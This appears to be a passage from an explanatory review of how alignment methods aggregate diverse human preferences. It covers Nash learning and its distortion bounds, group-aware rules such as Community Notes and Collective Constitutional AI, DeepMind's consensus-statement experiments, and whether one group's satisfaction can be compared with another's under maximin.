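*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) compared standard training with a form of Nash learning in a small experiment. The researchers trained Google's Gemma 2 2B to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 simulated comparisons. Sixty percent of the simulated people ranked blue first, red second and green last, and the rest ranked red first, green second and blue last. Standard training almost always produced red, the Borda winner, while Nash learning almost always produced blue. When the researchers removed green from the options, standard training switched to blue. When majority preferences formed a cycle, so that each colour lost to one of the others, Nash learning produced each colour about a third of the time, and standard training converged on green.

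Maura-Rivero and colleagues treat the choice of red as a failure because most people prefer blue. But everyone ranks red first or second, and 40 percent rank blue last. If first place is worth 2, second place 1 and last place 0, red has higher mean welfare (1.4 against 1.2) and a higher minimum utility. The experiment confirms that training produces the outcomes theory predicts, but those outcomes can leave people worse off.

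### How much welfare comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how far a method that sees only comparisons can fall short of the best mean welfare. They define its distortion as

highest achievable mean welfare / mean welfare of the trained policy

for whichever population makes this ratio largest. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. The analysis makes four main assumptions:

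- Every utility lies between 0 and 1.
- Each rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in utility multiplied by a number η. This number measures how decisively raters choose, and it is the same for everyone.
- The number of comparisons is unlimited.
- There is one prompt, and the policy can give its responses any probabilities that the distance limit allows.

Suppose that η is 5. One special response has a value of 1 for 20 percent of raters and 0 for the rest, while every other response has a value of 0 for that 20 percent and 0.1 for the rest. The special response's mean value is 0.2, and each of the others has a mean of 0.08. Yet raters split almost exactly evenly between any two responses. The minority has ten times as much at stake as the majority, but its choices are only about four times as far from an even split, because nobody can choose a response more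 than 100 percent of the time. The majority is four times as large, so the two groups' preferences nearly cancel out. With many responses and one comparison from each rater, a rule can identify the special response only by guessing, and a wrong guess achieves 40 percent of the best mean welfare.

By refining this construction, Gölz and colleagues prove that no rule based on one comparison per rater can guarantee a distortion lower than

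(η/2) × (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η)

This is close to η/2 when η is large. Nash learning achieves the formula's value exactly. For pooled reward learning without a distance limit, the distortion is at least about η when η is large, and at most the square of the formula, or about η²/4.

| η | Nash learning (the best possible) | Upper limit for pooled reward learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
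| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The proof for Nash learning starts from the fact that its policy wins at least half its comparisons against any rival, including the policy with the highest mean welfare. Win rates follow the logistic function, which can be enclosed between two straight lines. One line has the curve's slope at a utility gap of 0, where the curve is steepest, and the other has the curve's average slope between gaps of 0 and 1. Replacing the curve with these lines turns the statement about win rates into one about mean utilities, which can differ by a factor of at most the ratio of the two slopes, and this ratio is the formula above. The proof for pooled reward learning uses this step twice, so its limit is the square of that ratio.

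Pooling can do much worse when the policy must stay close to the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which pooling's distortion grows exponentially with η. Raters mostly compare two responses with a third, which the reference policy hardly ever produces. The scores of the first two then depend on how they fare against the third, and can come out in the wrong order. The distance limit prevents the policy from switching to the third response, so it must choose between the two with unreliable scores. Nash learning keeps its guarantee because it competes only against policies within the same distance. This case requires raters to compare a very different mix of responses from the one the reference policy produces. How badly pooling can do when the two mixes match is an open question.

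These are worst cases, and the two methods often agree. In the four-response example, both choose A, whose mean of 6.0 is close to the best possible 6.2. The guarantee weakens as raters become more decisive and disappears if they are completely decisive. Distortion also doesn't measure how welfare is divided between groups, even when it equals 1.

### Nash learning for each group

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning's guarantee to groups. Nash learning guarantees the whole population a certain fraction of its best mean welfare. With enough data, the paper's algorithm, GLHF, guarantees every group at least that fraction of its own best mean welfare. It keeps a separate lottery for each group and mixes the lotteries for people who belong to several. Small groups need a larger dataset, because each group's error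 depends on how many comparisons come from its members. Like Ramesh and colleagues' method, GLHF requires knowing which groups a user belongs to, and it gives different groups different responses.

The researchers tested it on two sets of ratings, which let them measure welfare directly. In the first, 3,369 people had rated four coffees. In the second, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six explanations of why the sky is blue while playing 16 personas. The algorithms received one simulated comparison per rater. The table gives the average distortion for the worst-served group, measured against the best single lottery for that group.

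| Method | Coffees | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Picking at random, with no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For the coffees, the worst-served group did worse under Nash learning than under random picking. Nash learning raised mean welfare across the population but lowered it for several groups. Random picking did badly on the explanations partly because two of the six were wrong. In these tests, raters always chose the option they had rated higher, so the theory's guarantees didn't apply. When Brodkey and colleagues had raters sometimes choose the option they had rated lower, with η at 4, GLHF still did clearly better than Nash learning, at 1.09 against 1.27 for the coffees.

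The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at part of the data, which may have favoured groups with distinctive tastes. They also did not include a pooled reward model, so the gain comes from knowing which groups a user belongs to, and the tests cannot show whether Nash learning serves people better than standard training.

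## How do rules that reward agreement across groups work with real people?

Rules that reward agreement across groups can select texts that people on opposite sides accept. The social network X uses such a rule to decide which fact-checking notes to show, and researchers have used others to choose principles for a chatbot and to write joint statements for groups that disagree. None of these rules is maximin. Researchers at DeepMind asked people to rate the results of maximin and of mean welfare, and found no reliable difference.

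### How Community Notes separates quality from viewpoint

Community Notes lets X's users write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other users rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. If X published the notes with the highest average rating, a large group of like-minded users could publish whatever it liked. *Birdwatch* (2022), which describes the system under its original name, instead predicts each rating as

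predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm finds the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings, and X uses the note's score to decide whether to publish it. The algorithm learns whatever division best accounts for how ratings vary, as *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains, and nobody labels raters as left or right. If one side likes a note and the other does not, the product of the viewpoints explains the pattern and the note's score stays low. If both sides like it, the note's score has to rise, because the product can only raise the prediction for one side by lowering it for the other.

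Under the current thresholds, given in *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), a note needs a score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5. It must also pass several other checks. The table applies these two thresholds to four invented notes. In this example, raters form two camps, with viewpoints of 1 and −1, and both camps have rated every note many times. Each camp's average is measured from the rating its members usually give.

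| Note | First camp's average | Second camp's average | Note's score | Note's viewpoint | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.45 | +0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | Yes |
| 2 | +0.70 | −0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 | No |
| 3 | +0.70 | +0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 4 | +0.35 | +0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | No |

The score here is the midpoint between the camps' averages, however many ratings each camp supplied. If 90 percent of note 2's ratings came from the first camp, the note's plain average would be 0.61 above the usual level, but its score would still be 0.25. The formula therefore stops the larger camp from winning by numbers alone, much as balancing the data did in Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments.

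Maximin would instead rank note 4 above note 3, because the less satisfied camp rates note 4 higher. The two thresholds create only a low floor. In this example, a note could pass even if one camp rated it almost 0.1 below that camp's usual level.

When only one camp has rated a note, the ratings can't show whether its support comes from quality or viewpoint. The algorithm then divides the support using penalties that keep all the fitted numbers small. The penalty on a note's score is five times the penalty on its viewpoint, so most of the support is attributed to viewpoint. If the first camp rates a note 0.6 above its usual level and nobody else rates it, the note gets a score of about 0.1 and a viewpoint of about 0.5. To be published, a note therefore needs support from the other camp, not just a lack of opposition.

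The same penalty holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that each note in effect starts with about nine neutral ratings. To reach the threshold score of 0.40, a note with ten real ratings needs them to average 0.76 above the expected level, while a note with fifty needs an average of only 0.47 above it. Oddly, a mildly favourable rating can drop a note below this threshold, because any rating less than 0.40 above the expected level lowers the score of a note already at 0.40.

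X gives each rater a single viewpoint number "to avoid overfitting", according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026). So if users divide along two separate lines, such as economics and religion, a note can get credit for bridging one division while the system misses the other.

### Accuracy, delay and the notes nobody sees

The notes seem to be accurate where experts have checked them. In a study that Laprevotte cites, medical professionals judged 98 percent of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate. That topic has an unusually large body of settled evidence, so the figure may not hold for political claims. Other studies found that a note reduces reshares of a misleading post by 45 to 62 percent. However, notes have typically appeared after about 80 percent of a post's engagement has occurred.

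Estimates of the delay depend on when researchers start counting. Laprevotte cites an average of 26 hours from the post to the published note, while the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) gives a median of more than 15 hours. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) counted only from when the note was written and found a median of 6.2 hours and a mean of 21.7. On health topics, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that the first note took a median of 10.4 hours to appear and raters took another 7.2 hours to reach a verdict, so much of the delay comes before there is a note to rate.

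X publishes only about 9 percent of the notes people propose, and Meta, which runs a similar system, publishes 6 percent. Many notes fail for lack of ratings rather than lack of agreement. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that had passed all the main algorithm's checks except the score threshold. A third of them would have reached the threshold if they had received enough further ratings like the ones they already had. The shortage is getting worse. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that submissions rose by 59 percent between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35 percent, so the total number of ratings hardly changed.

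Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong as those behind several notes that X has already published. The rule compares each camp's ratings separately, so strong support in one camp cannot make up for weak support in the other. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule reproduced 75 percent of X's decisions to publish and added 35,945 notes. Raters sampled from the wider population graded the additions about as highly as the notes that only X's system published. But where both systems published a note, the new rule published it a median of only 0.9 hours sooner.

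A rule that requires support from both sides also lets either side block approval. In simulations that Laprevotte cites, a coordinated group of 5 to 20 percent of raters could suppress helpful notes it targeted.

### Choosing a chatbot's principles by group-aware consensus

Community Notes uses a cross-group rule to select individual texts. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) used one to select the principles for training a chatbot. The researchers, from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, built on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which a language model judges responses against a written list of principles, called a constitution.

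The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, though they screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people propose statements and vote on each other's. They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after moderators removed those that were duplicates, nonsense or irrelevant. Polis then sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns, one nearly twice as large as the other.

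The researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus:

consensus = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees)

Suppose 99 percent of the larger group and 70 percent of the smaller one agree with a statement. Its consensus score is 0.69, although about 89 percent of all participants support it. A statement that 86 percent of each group supports scores 0.74 and ranks higher, despite less overall support. The score is Nash welfare with groups weighted equally instead of by size.

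Huang and colleagues took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723. Because the score multiplies the groups' shares and no share can exceed 1, every chosen statement had the support of at least 72.3 percent of each group. The rule differs from maximin, which would rank a statement with 84 percent support in both groups above one with 100 percent in one group and 73 percent in the other. Under this rule, the first scores 0.71 and fails, while the second scores 0.73 and passes. The same cut-off is also stricter when there are more groups. A statement with 90 percent support in every group scores 0.81 with two groups but 0.59 with five.

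To turn the statements into training principles, the researchers merged overlapping ones and reworded each as an instruction. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained one model on the public constitution, whose principles were determined by the cross-group rule, and another on Anthropic's own. They kept everything else the same, including the human comparisons about helpfulness.

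The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The resulting models differed in some ways:

- The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, with a comparatively large drop for disability.
- The models performed almost identically in general knowledge (72.3 percent against 72.4) and school mathematics (85.6 against 85.2).
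- Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. On harmlessness, the standard model led by 22 points on the Elo scale, equivalent to winning about 53 percent of comparisons, which was only just statistically significant.
- On political survey questions, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every group from very conservative to very liberal.

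The last result may seem strange, because the model's principles came from a representative sample. Huang and colleagues attribute it to the principles about impartiality, which made the model decline to give opinions more often. Participants agreed that a chatbot should be neutral, and a chatbot that follows this principle will answer surveys differently than any of them would.

This comparison measures the effect of changing the constitution, not the effect of multiplying the groups' support. To isolate the rule, the researchers would have needed a third model, trained on the statements with the highest overall support. The rule might have made little difference, because most statements were not divisive. On the median statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed were 75 percentage points apart. The paper also does not report whether members of each opinion group preferred the model that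 their votes helped shape.

### When the average and the worst case were compared directly

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues compared several welfare rules. They asked small groups of people in Britain to write opinions on questions such as whether to lower the speed limit. Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model, then wrote a statement meant to be acceptable to everyone in the group. Across training and testing, 3,211 people took part in 746 groups.

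For each question, the system worked in four steps:

1. A fine-tuned version of Chinchilla read all the opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements.
2. A reward model read one participant's opinion and one candidate, and predicted how much that participant would agree with it. It repeated this for every participant and candidate.
3. A welfare function combined the predictions for each candidate into one score.
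4. The group saw the candidate with the highest score, and each member rated their agreement from 1 to 7.

The welfare function could be any power mean, including mean welfare, Nash welfare and maximin. Here maximin protected the individual likely to disagree most, rather than a group of raters.

When the system used mean welfare, its statements won more than 70 percent of comparisons against those that Chinchilla wrote from a prompt without fine-tuning. They also won when the researchers compared only the lowest rating in each group, so the most dissatisfied members benefited too. Participants had started on different sides of about half the questions, and in 41 percent of those cases, at least one of the system's statements got some degree of agreement from everyone.

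The statements also reflected what particular people had written. The researchers sometimes withheld one or two opinions from the model without telling the group. Participants whose opinions were withheld rated their agreement with the statements 0.47 points lower than the others did, but rated the writing quality about the same.

Bakker and colleagues then ran a separate experiment in which the system selected statements by mean welfare, Nash welfare or maximin. If the choice of rule mattered, each rule's statements should have scored best by that rule's own standard, but none did. The only difference larger than expected by chance was that statements chosen by mean welfare had a higher lowest rating than those chosen by maximin, the rule meant to maximize the lowest rating.

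One explanation is that the candidates were already compromises. In the earlier example with responses A to D, the rules disagreed because every option that was better for one group was worse for the other. A fifth response worth 8 to the majority and 6 to the minority would have the highest mean welfare (7.2), Nash welfare (7.1) and minimum (6), so all three rules would choose it. Bakker and colleagues offer a similar explanation, noting that even their mean-welfare system raised the lowest ratings.

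The selection step also had little effect on the results, so the choice of rule could make little difference. Choosing the best of 16 candidates by mean welfare, instead of using a single unselected one, raised the odds of a higher agreement rating by only about 13 percent on familiar topics and 30 percent on new ones.

The experiment may also have put maximin at a disadvantage. As in MaxMin-RLHF, the scores came from comparisons. These don't establish how high one person's scores should be relative to another's, so the system could have misjudged who was worst off. Prediction errors also matter more under maximin. They partly cancel out in an average over five people, but the lowest of five predictions is often low because of an error. So although the null result is good evidence about this system, it is weak evidence that the two rules would produce the same results with accurate, comparable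 scores.

### Why the Habermas Machine uses rankings

DeepMind's next system, the Habermas Machine, dropped welfare functions (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*). It still generates candidates and predicts each participant's reaction, but it uses the predictions only to rank the candidates for each person. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), the team explains that welfare functions rest on the questionable assumption that one person's strength of preference can be weighed against another's. They may also reward participants who exaggerate.

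The system combines the rankings by the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs by majority preference. A statement that beats every other wins. If the majorities form a cycle, the method compares chains of victories, and each chain is only as strong as its narrowest victory. Suppose 70 percent prefer statement 1 to statement 2, 65 percent prefer 2 to 3, and 60 percent prefer 3 to 1. Statement 1 beats statement 3 through statement 2 with a strength of 65, while statement 3 beats statement 1 directly with a strength of only 60, so statement 1 wins. Adding near-duplicates of a statement does not split its support, so the method avoids the problem they cause for Borda count.

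Participants, usually in groups of five, ranked several of the machine's statements, and the Schulze method picked a winner. The participants then wrote criticisms of the winning statement, and the machine wrote revised statements for another vote. In all, 5,734 people took part in the experiments.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 439 participants in 75 groups and made one member of each group the mediator. The others preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time and the mediator's 44 percent. The mediators had training and the promise of a bonus for winning, but they were not professionals. The preference for the machine's statements remained after the researchers controlled for their greater length. The result shows that the system as a whole works but provides little evidence about the Schulze method, because the human mediators did not use a different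 rule to choose among candidate statements.

The Schulze method gives minorities no special protection. In the example with responses A to D, it selects A, which is worth nothing to 40 percent of raters. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) objects that the method overrides a minority to satisfy even a slight majority. It proposes a rule that guarantees minorities some influence and lets them avoid the statements they dislike most. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) scores each statement by how well it serves the worst-off participant, but tested this only with simulated participants.

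The machine's statements still reflected minority opinions. Tessler and colleagues used a numerical representation of the text to place each opinion and statement on a scale from agreement to disagreement. Minorities made up 29 percent of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Participants' criticisms of the first statements probably account for the increase. Participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 percent of the time. In a further experiment with 245 people, statements written with the criticisms ranked higher than statements written without them.

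These weights describe the text, not how satisfied the minority was with it. Outside judges found no significant difference between the machine and the human mediators in whether their statements included the minority view. As participants changed their opinions, the majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26 percent. Groups became less divided overall, but not when people only read one another's opinions.

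### What laboratories report about their own models

OpenAI has since collected public views on the rules for its own models. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) describes how the company's Democratic Inputs programme funded ten teams in 2023 to design ways for the public to take part. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a larger exercise, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of several sensitive prompts. OpenAI then had a language model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

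This average does not show how the disagreement was distributed. Everyone might have disagreed with a fifth of the rankings, or a fifth of the participants might have disagreed with all of them. Maximin would treat these two cases very differently.

OpenAI used the participants' rankings and explanations to draft changes to the Model Spec, then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest after internal review. It focused on preferences shared across the crowd, which is an informal way of rewarding agreement, with no formula and no defined groups. It did not ask participants whether they approved of the final proposals. OpenAI acknowledges that no single default will satisfy everyone where values conflict, and it leaves those cases to future research. The choice between mean welfare and maximin matters most in those cases.

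No leading laboratory appears to have reported using maximin, Nash welfare or a cross-group score to combine raters' comparisons when training a model for release. Some may have tried one of these without publishing it, but Halpern and colleagues find that many prominent systems train on majority labels.

### What the trials can and cannot show about maximin

The trials show that people who disagree can often accept the same text, and that a system can look for such texts without making the most dissatisfied people worse off. This weakens one objection to maximin, that protecting a minority always leaves the majority worse off. It also weakens one argument for maximin, because Bakker and colleagues got the same benefit by maximising the average.

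The results may not carry over to training a chatbot for everyone. In Bakker and colleagues' experiments, the worst-off person was one of four or five people, and the system had usually received that person's opinion. A developer with thousands of raters would have to apply maximin to groups instead. The statements were also meant only to win agreement. For someone asking a chatbot for advice, a definite answer may be more useful than one that nobody objects to.

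X and chatbots also differ in what they can do when no option has enough support. X can leave a post without a note, and usually does, but a chatbot has to respond in some way. A refusal is not neutral, because raters often disagree about whether to refuse. A training rule that required agreement across groups would also need a rule for prompts where no response achieves it.

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes a standard for chatbots that comes close to maximin. On a controversial topic, the best answer is the one that as many people as possible on each side say fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage approving on every side. Requiring equal approval can conflict with maximin. If 80 percent of each side approve of one answer, and 85 percent of one side and 95 percent of the other approve of a second, a strict reading of the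 standard favours the first answer and maximin favours the second. Because the standard counts people who approve, developers could test it with a survey, without measuring how strongly anyone feels. Stray describes such a survey but gives no results.

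## Can one group's satisfaction be compared with another's?

A developer who uses maximin has to know which group is worst off. Raters' preference data does not show this, because raters compare responses with one another and never compare their own satisfaction with another group's. A developer can assume a way to compare satisfaction across groups, but the choice of assumption can change which group counts as worst off, and published maximin methods make different assumptions.

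### What comparisons leave open

Lambert notes that adding the same constant to every score leaves the Bradley-Terry formula's predictions unchanged. Raters compare only responses to the same prompt, so a developer could add 3 to one group's scores for every response to a prompt without changing the choices that group's reward model predicts.

With a single reward model, adding a constant to every score doesn't change which policy is best. Under maximin, it can change which group the policy is trained for. If two groups' average scores are 2.0 and 0.5, adding 2 to all of the second group's scores would make MaxMin-RLHF train for the first group instead, even though no rater had changed an answer. In practice, the level of a reward model's scores can depend on incidental details, such as the random numbers from which training starts.

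The scale of the scores is uncertain for a different reason. If raters waver as the formula predicts, larger score gaps mean more decisive choices, so the data determine the size of the fitted gaps. But those gaps measure how consistently a group answers, which may not match how much it has at stake. Suppose the members of a group all value A at 2 units more than B, and so choose A 88 percent of the time. If carelessness reverses one answer in five, they choose A only 73 percent of the time. The fitted gap then falls to about 1, and the group appears to care half as much as a careful group with the same preferences.

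*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparison frequencies alone cannot separate how much raters value a response from how much attention they pay or which answer they give by default. Attention can also vary from one question to the next. An even split may mean that two responses are equally good, or that nobody read them closely enough to tell them apart. Asking each rater two questions can reveal which types of preference exist, but it still does not separate value from attention and default answers.

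If a rater always chooses the response they value more, we can't infer the scale of their utilities, because multiplying them all by the same positive number changes none of the rater's choices. Narens and Luce (1983) quote an early version of this worry from the economist William Stanley Jevons, who saw no way to compare feelings in two minds. He wrote that, for all we know, one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than the other.

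### How the winner changes

In the earlier example, 60 percent of raters value responses A, B, C and D at 10, 9, 7 and 5, and the other 40 percent value them at 0, 2, 4 and 5. The table shows which response wins if we double the minority's utilities (0, 4, 8 and 10) or add 3 to each (3, 5, 7 and 8). Neither change alters how the minority ranks the responses.

| Rule | Original utilities | Minority's utilities doubled | 3 added to the minority's utilities |
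|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | D | C | C |
| Mean welfare | B | C | B |
| Nash welfare | C | C | B |
| Borda count | A | A | A |

Maximin is the only rule that both changes affect. Under either change, the majority becomes the worse-off group if the policy produces D, and maximin chooses C because its minimum is 7, compared with 5 for D.

Adding 3 to the minority's utilities raises every response's mean by 1.2, so the mean ranking stays the same. Doubling the original utilities instead has the same effect as giving the minority more weight, and the response with the highest mean changes from B to C. Under Nash welfare, doubling leaves the ranking unchanged because it multiplies every response's score by the same factor. Adding 3 can change the ranking because it shrinks the minority's proportional gains. Moving from B to C originally doubled the minority's utility, but after the addition it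 raises that utility by only 40 percent.

Maximin originally selected D only because the majority's utilities started at a higher level. If we subtract 5 from each of them, they become 5, 4, 2 and 0, which are the minority's values in reverse order. Under maximin, B and C would then tie for first with a minimum of 2, and A and D would tie for last with a minimum of 0.

### What each rule needs to know

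Economists worked out these requirements in the 1970s. They asked which changes to people's utilities leave a rule's ranking the same, since a rule that ignores a change does not need the information that the change destroys. Applied to groups, the answers are:

| Rule | What the developer must know | Changes that never affect the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Whether one group's level is higher than another's | Any increasing transformation, if it is the same for all groups |
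| Mean welfare | How one group's gain compares with another's loss | A different constant added for each group, and one scale factor for all |
| Nash welfare | Where each group's zero lies | A different scale factor for each group |
| Borda count | How each group ranks the responses | Any increasing transformation, different for each group |

d’Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, proved that the first two requirements come close to determining the rule. They began with three conditions. If an option is better for someone and worse for nobody, it must rank higher. People's names must not matter. And the ranking of two options must depend only on people's utilities for those two. If a rule can compare gains but not levels, mean welfare is the only one that meets these conditions.

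A rule that can compare levels of satisfaction but not gains must be leximin, the tie-breaking version of maximin. The proof also assumes that people who are indifferent between all the options have no influence, and that the rule is not the reverse of leximin, which puts the best-off person first. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, reviews related results, including his own from 1980, that lead from comparable levels to maximin.

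Comparison data can't show whether one group is more satisfied than another, or whether it gains more from a change. At best, they give each group's utilities up to an unknown constant and an unknown scale. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that this information is not enough to escape Kenneth Arrow's earlier impossibility result for rankings alone. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) restate Sen's result in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*. With only this information, a rule that ranks two options using only people's utilities for those options, respects unanimity and does not jump when utilities change slightly must always follow one particular person's preferences.

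The reason is that we can call someone's gain from moving from B to C large only by comparing it with another of the same person's gains, which involves a third option, or with somebody else's. Borda count avoids Sen's result by letting other options matter, which is why the order of X and Y in Siththaranjan and colleagues' example depended on Z.

Even if we could compare both levels and gains, we could not use every compromise between mean welfare and maximin. Suppose, as Roberts does, that a society of two people considers utilities of 10 and 10 equally as good as 8 and 14. If only levels and gains have meaning, it must also consider 9 and 12 equally good, and 6 and 18. Each unit the worse-off person loses must always be offset by a gain of two units for the other, however unequal they become. A rule that requires a larger offsetting gain as the gap widens needs a fixed reference point,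 such as a zero that marks a useless response. The power means between mean welfare and Nash welfare need both this shared zero and a shared unit.

### Assumptions that make scores comparable

In a later survey, *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) describe choosing comparable utilities as a preparatory step that involves value judgments, on which rational observers can disagree completely. The next table applies five measures of satisfaction to the original example, assuming that the reference policy produces the four responses equally often.

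| Measure of satisfaction | Majority under C | Minority under C | Maximin's choice | Choice after doubling the minority's utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility as given | 7 | 4 | D | C |
| Gain over the reference policy | −0.75 | 1.25 | B or C | C |
| Regret (shortfall from the group's best response) | 3 | 1 | B or C | C |
| Position in the group's own range, from 0 to 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | B or C | B or C |
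| Win rate against the reference policy | 37.5% | 62.5% | B or C | B or C |

If the policy produces C, the minority is worse off than the majority by raw utility, but the majority is worse off by the other four measures. Those four discard the groups' utility levels, which leaves two groups with mirror-image preferences, so B and C tie under maximin.

Measuring each group's gain over the reference policy treats the starting point as fair. If the reference policy already serves one group well and another badly, equal gains leave that gap unchanged. The measure suits a developer who wants to ensure that preference training makes no group worse off. It removes the unknown constants but not the unknown scales, so doubling the minority's utilities still changes the result.

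Regret also removes only the constants. It gives priority to the groups that lose most by compromising, such as the poorer students in the student-aid example. But a group could have large regret because its ideal is extravagant, even if it is already better off than every other group.

Rescaling each group's utilities so that its worst response scores 0 and its best scores 1 removes both unknowns, but only by assuming that every group has the same amount at stake. In the student-aid example, a well-off student's minor annoyance would then count as much as a poorer student's chance of paying for college. Leaving the grant out would have the higher mean welfare, 0.8 to 0.2, although mentioning it raises the mean on the original scale.

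Rescaling also makes the result depend on bad responses that no policy should produce. Suppose we add a fifth response, F, worth 5 to the majority and −10 to the minority. The minority's range now runs from −10 to 5, so B rises from 0.4 to 0.8 on its scale, while the majority's scale stays the same. Maximin then chooses B outright, because adding F makes the minority look nearly satisfied with every other response. A language model can produce endless terrible responses, so the developer has to decide which ones to include when setting the scales. d'Aspremont and Gevers observe that a voting procedure can generate comparisons between people as a by-product once other options may influence the ranking, but they doubt that such a ranking is suitable for judging social welfare.

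Developers can compare groups by win rate instead of by score. They measure how often each group prefers the trained model's response to the reference policy's, then raise the lowest rate. Win rates ignore how strongly people prefer a response, so a slight improvement counts the same as a vital one. Label noise also distorts them. If careless raters reverse a fifth of their answers, a true win rate of 70 percent appears as 62 percent, and maximin may prioritize the careless group over a dissatisfied one.

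Another approach is to collect evidence of intensity directly. Ratings can show levels as well as gains, if everyone uses the scale the same way. Clear descriptions of each point may help, though under maximin a group could still gain by exaggerating its dissatisfaction. Response times can also indicate intensity, because people tend to choose faster when they clearly prefer one option, and they are harder to manipulate without practice. But raters also differ in how fast they read and how carefully they work. Adjusting for each rater's usual speed would remove those differences, but it would also remove any sign that one rater cares more than another overall.

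A developer could instead ask people to judge which group a response serves worst. They would probably disagree, and combining their judgments would raise the original problem again. Roberts (1996) proved in *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility* that, under mild conditions, if these judgments compare only levels and gains, the combined judgment must follow one person's. Other combinations are possible only if the judgments also include a meaningful zero, and these must be weighted products.

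### What published maximin methods compare

Chakraborty and colleagues use three measures in the same paper: average scores in the algorithm, regret in the impossibility theorem, and win rates in the experiments. The algorithm's published steps don't include rescaling the scores. As the example shows, the worst-off group can differ depending on the measure, so a policy that raises the lowest score need not raise the lowest win rate.

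*Projection Optimization* also works with unnormalised scores. Its version of maximin requires every objective's average score, after the penalty for leaving the reference policy, to exceed the same threshold. That makes sense only if a given score means the same thing on every objective.

Zhong and colleagues are more open about the problem, stating that their guarantees hold only for the fixed constant they add to every party's reward. The size of that constant can change the Nash winner but not the maximin winner, because adding the same amount to everyone's reward doesn't affect who is worst off. Maximin does depend on the assumption that the constant is the same for every party.

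Mukherjee and colleagues rely on rewards that are linear in known features, but the zero point of each feature is still an arbitrary choice. In the earlier example of responses with 100 and 200 words, the group that strongly dislikes length had the lower scores. If the developer instead records length as the number of words above or below 300, the same weights give scores of 10 and 5 for that group, and 0.2 and 0.1 for the group that barely minds. The predicted choices stay the same, but the group that barely minds is now the worst-off. Taking the features from a language model's internal representation does not remove the arbitrary choice, because that representation has no natural zero either.

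MPO and MinMax-DPO compare regrets, so they avoid the problem of unknown constants but not that of unknown scales.

### Ranking policies instead of measuring satisfaction

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, propose a form of maximin that needs neither common levels nor a common scale. They measure how well a policy serves a person by the share of all possible policies that the person likes no better. Doubling someone's rewards or adding a constant leaves this share unchanged. The method, which they call max-quantile, has four steps:

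1. Estimate how each person's average reward varies across all possible policies.
2. Choose a target share, such as 50 percent, and check whether some policy reaches it for everyone.
3. Raise the target if such a policy exists and lower it if not, until the highest achievable target is clear.
4. Among the policies that reach this target, choose the one with the highest total reward, after putting each person's rewards on a scale from 0 to 1.

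In the four-response example, if each group counts as one person, the method would produce B and C half the time each. Each group would prefer this policy to about 59 percent of all possible policies. Doubling the minority's utilities, or adding 3 to them, would not change the result.

Alamdari and colleagues also prove that some policy always reaches at least 37 percent for everyone, regardless of how many people there are or how much they disagree. With four responses to one prompt, the figure is 42 percent. This guarantee is much stronger than any for raw scores, which could be arbitrarily low for someone.

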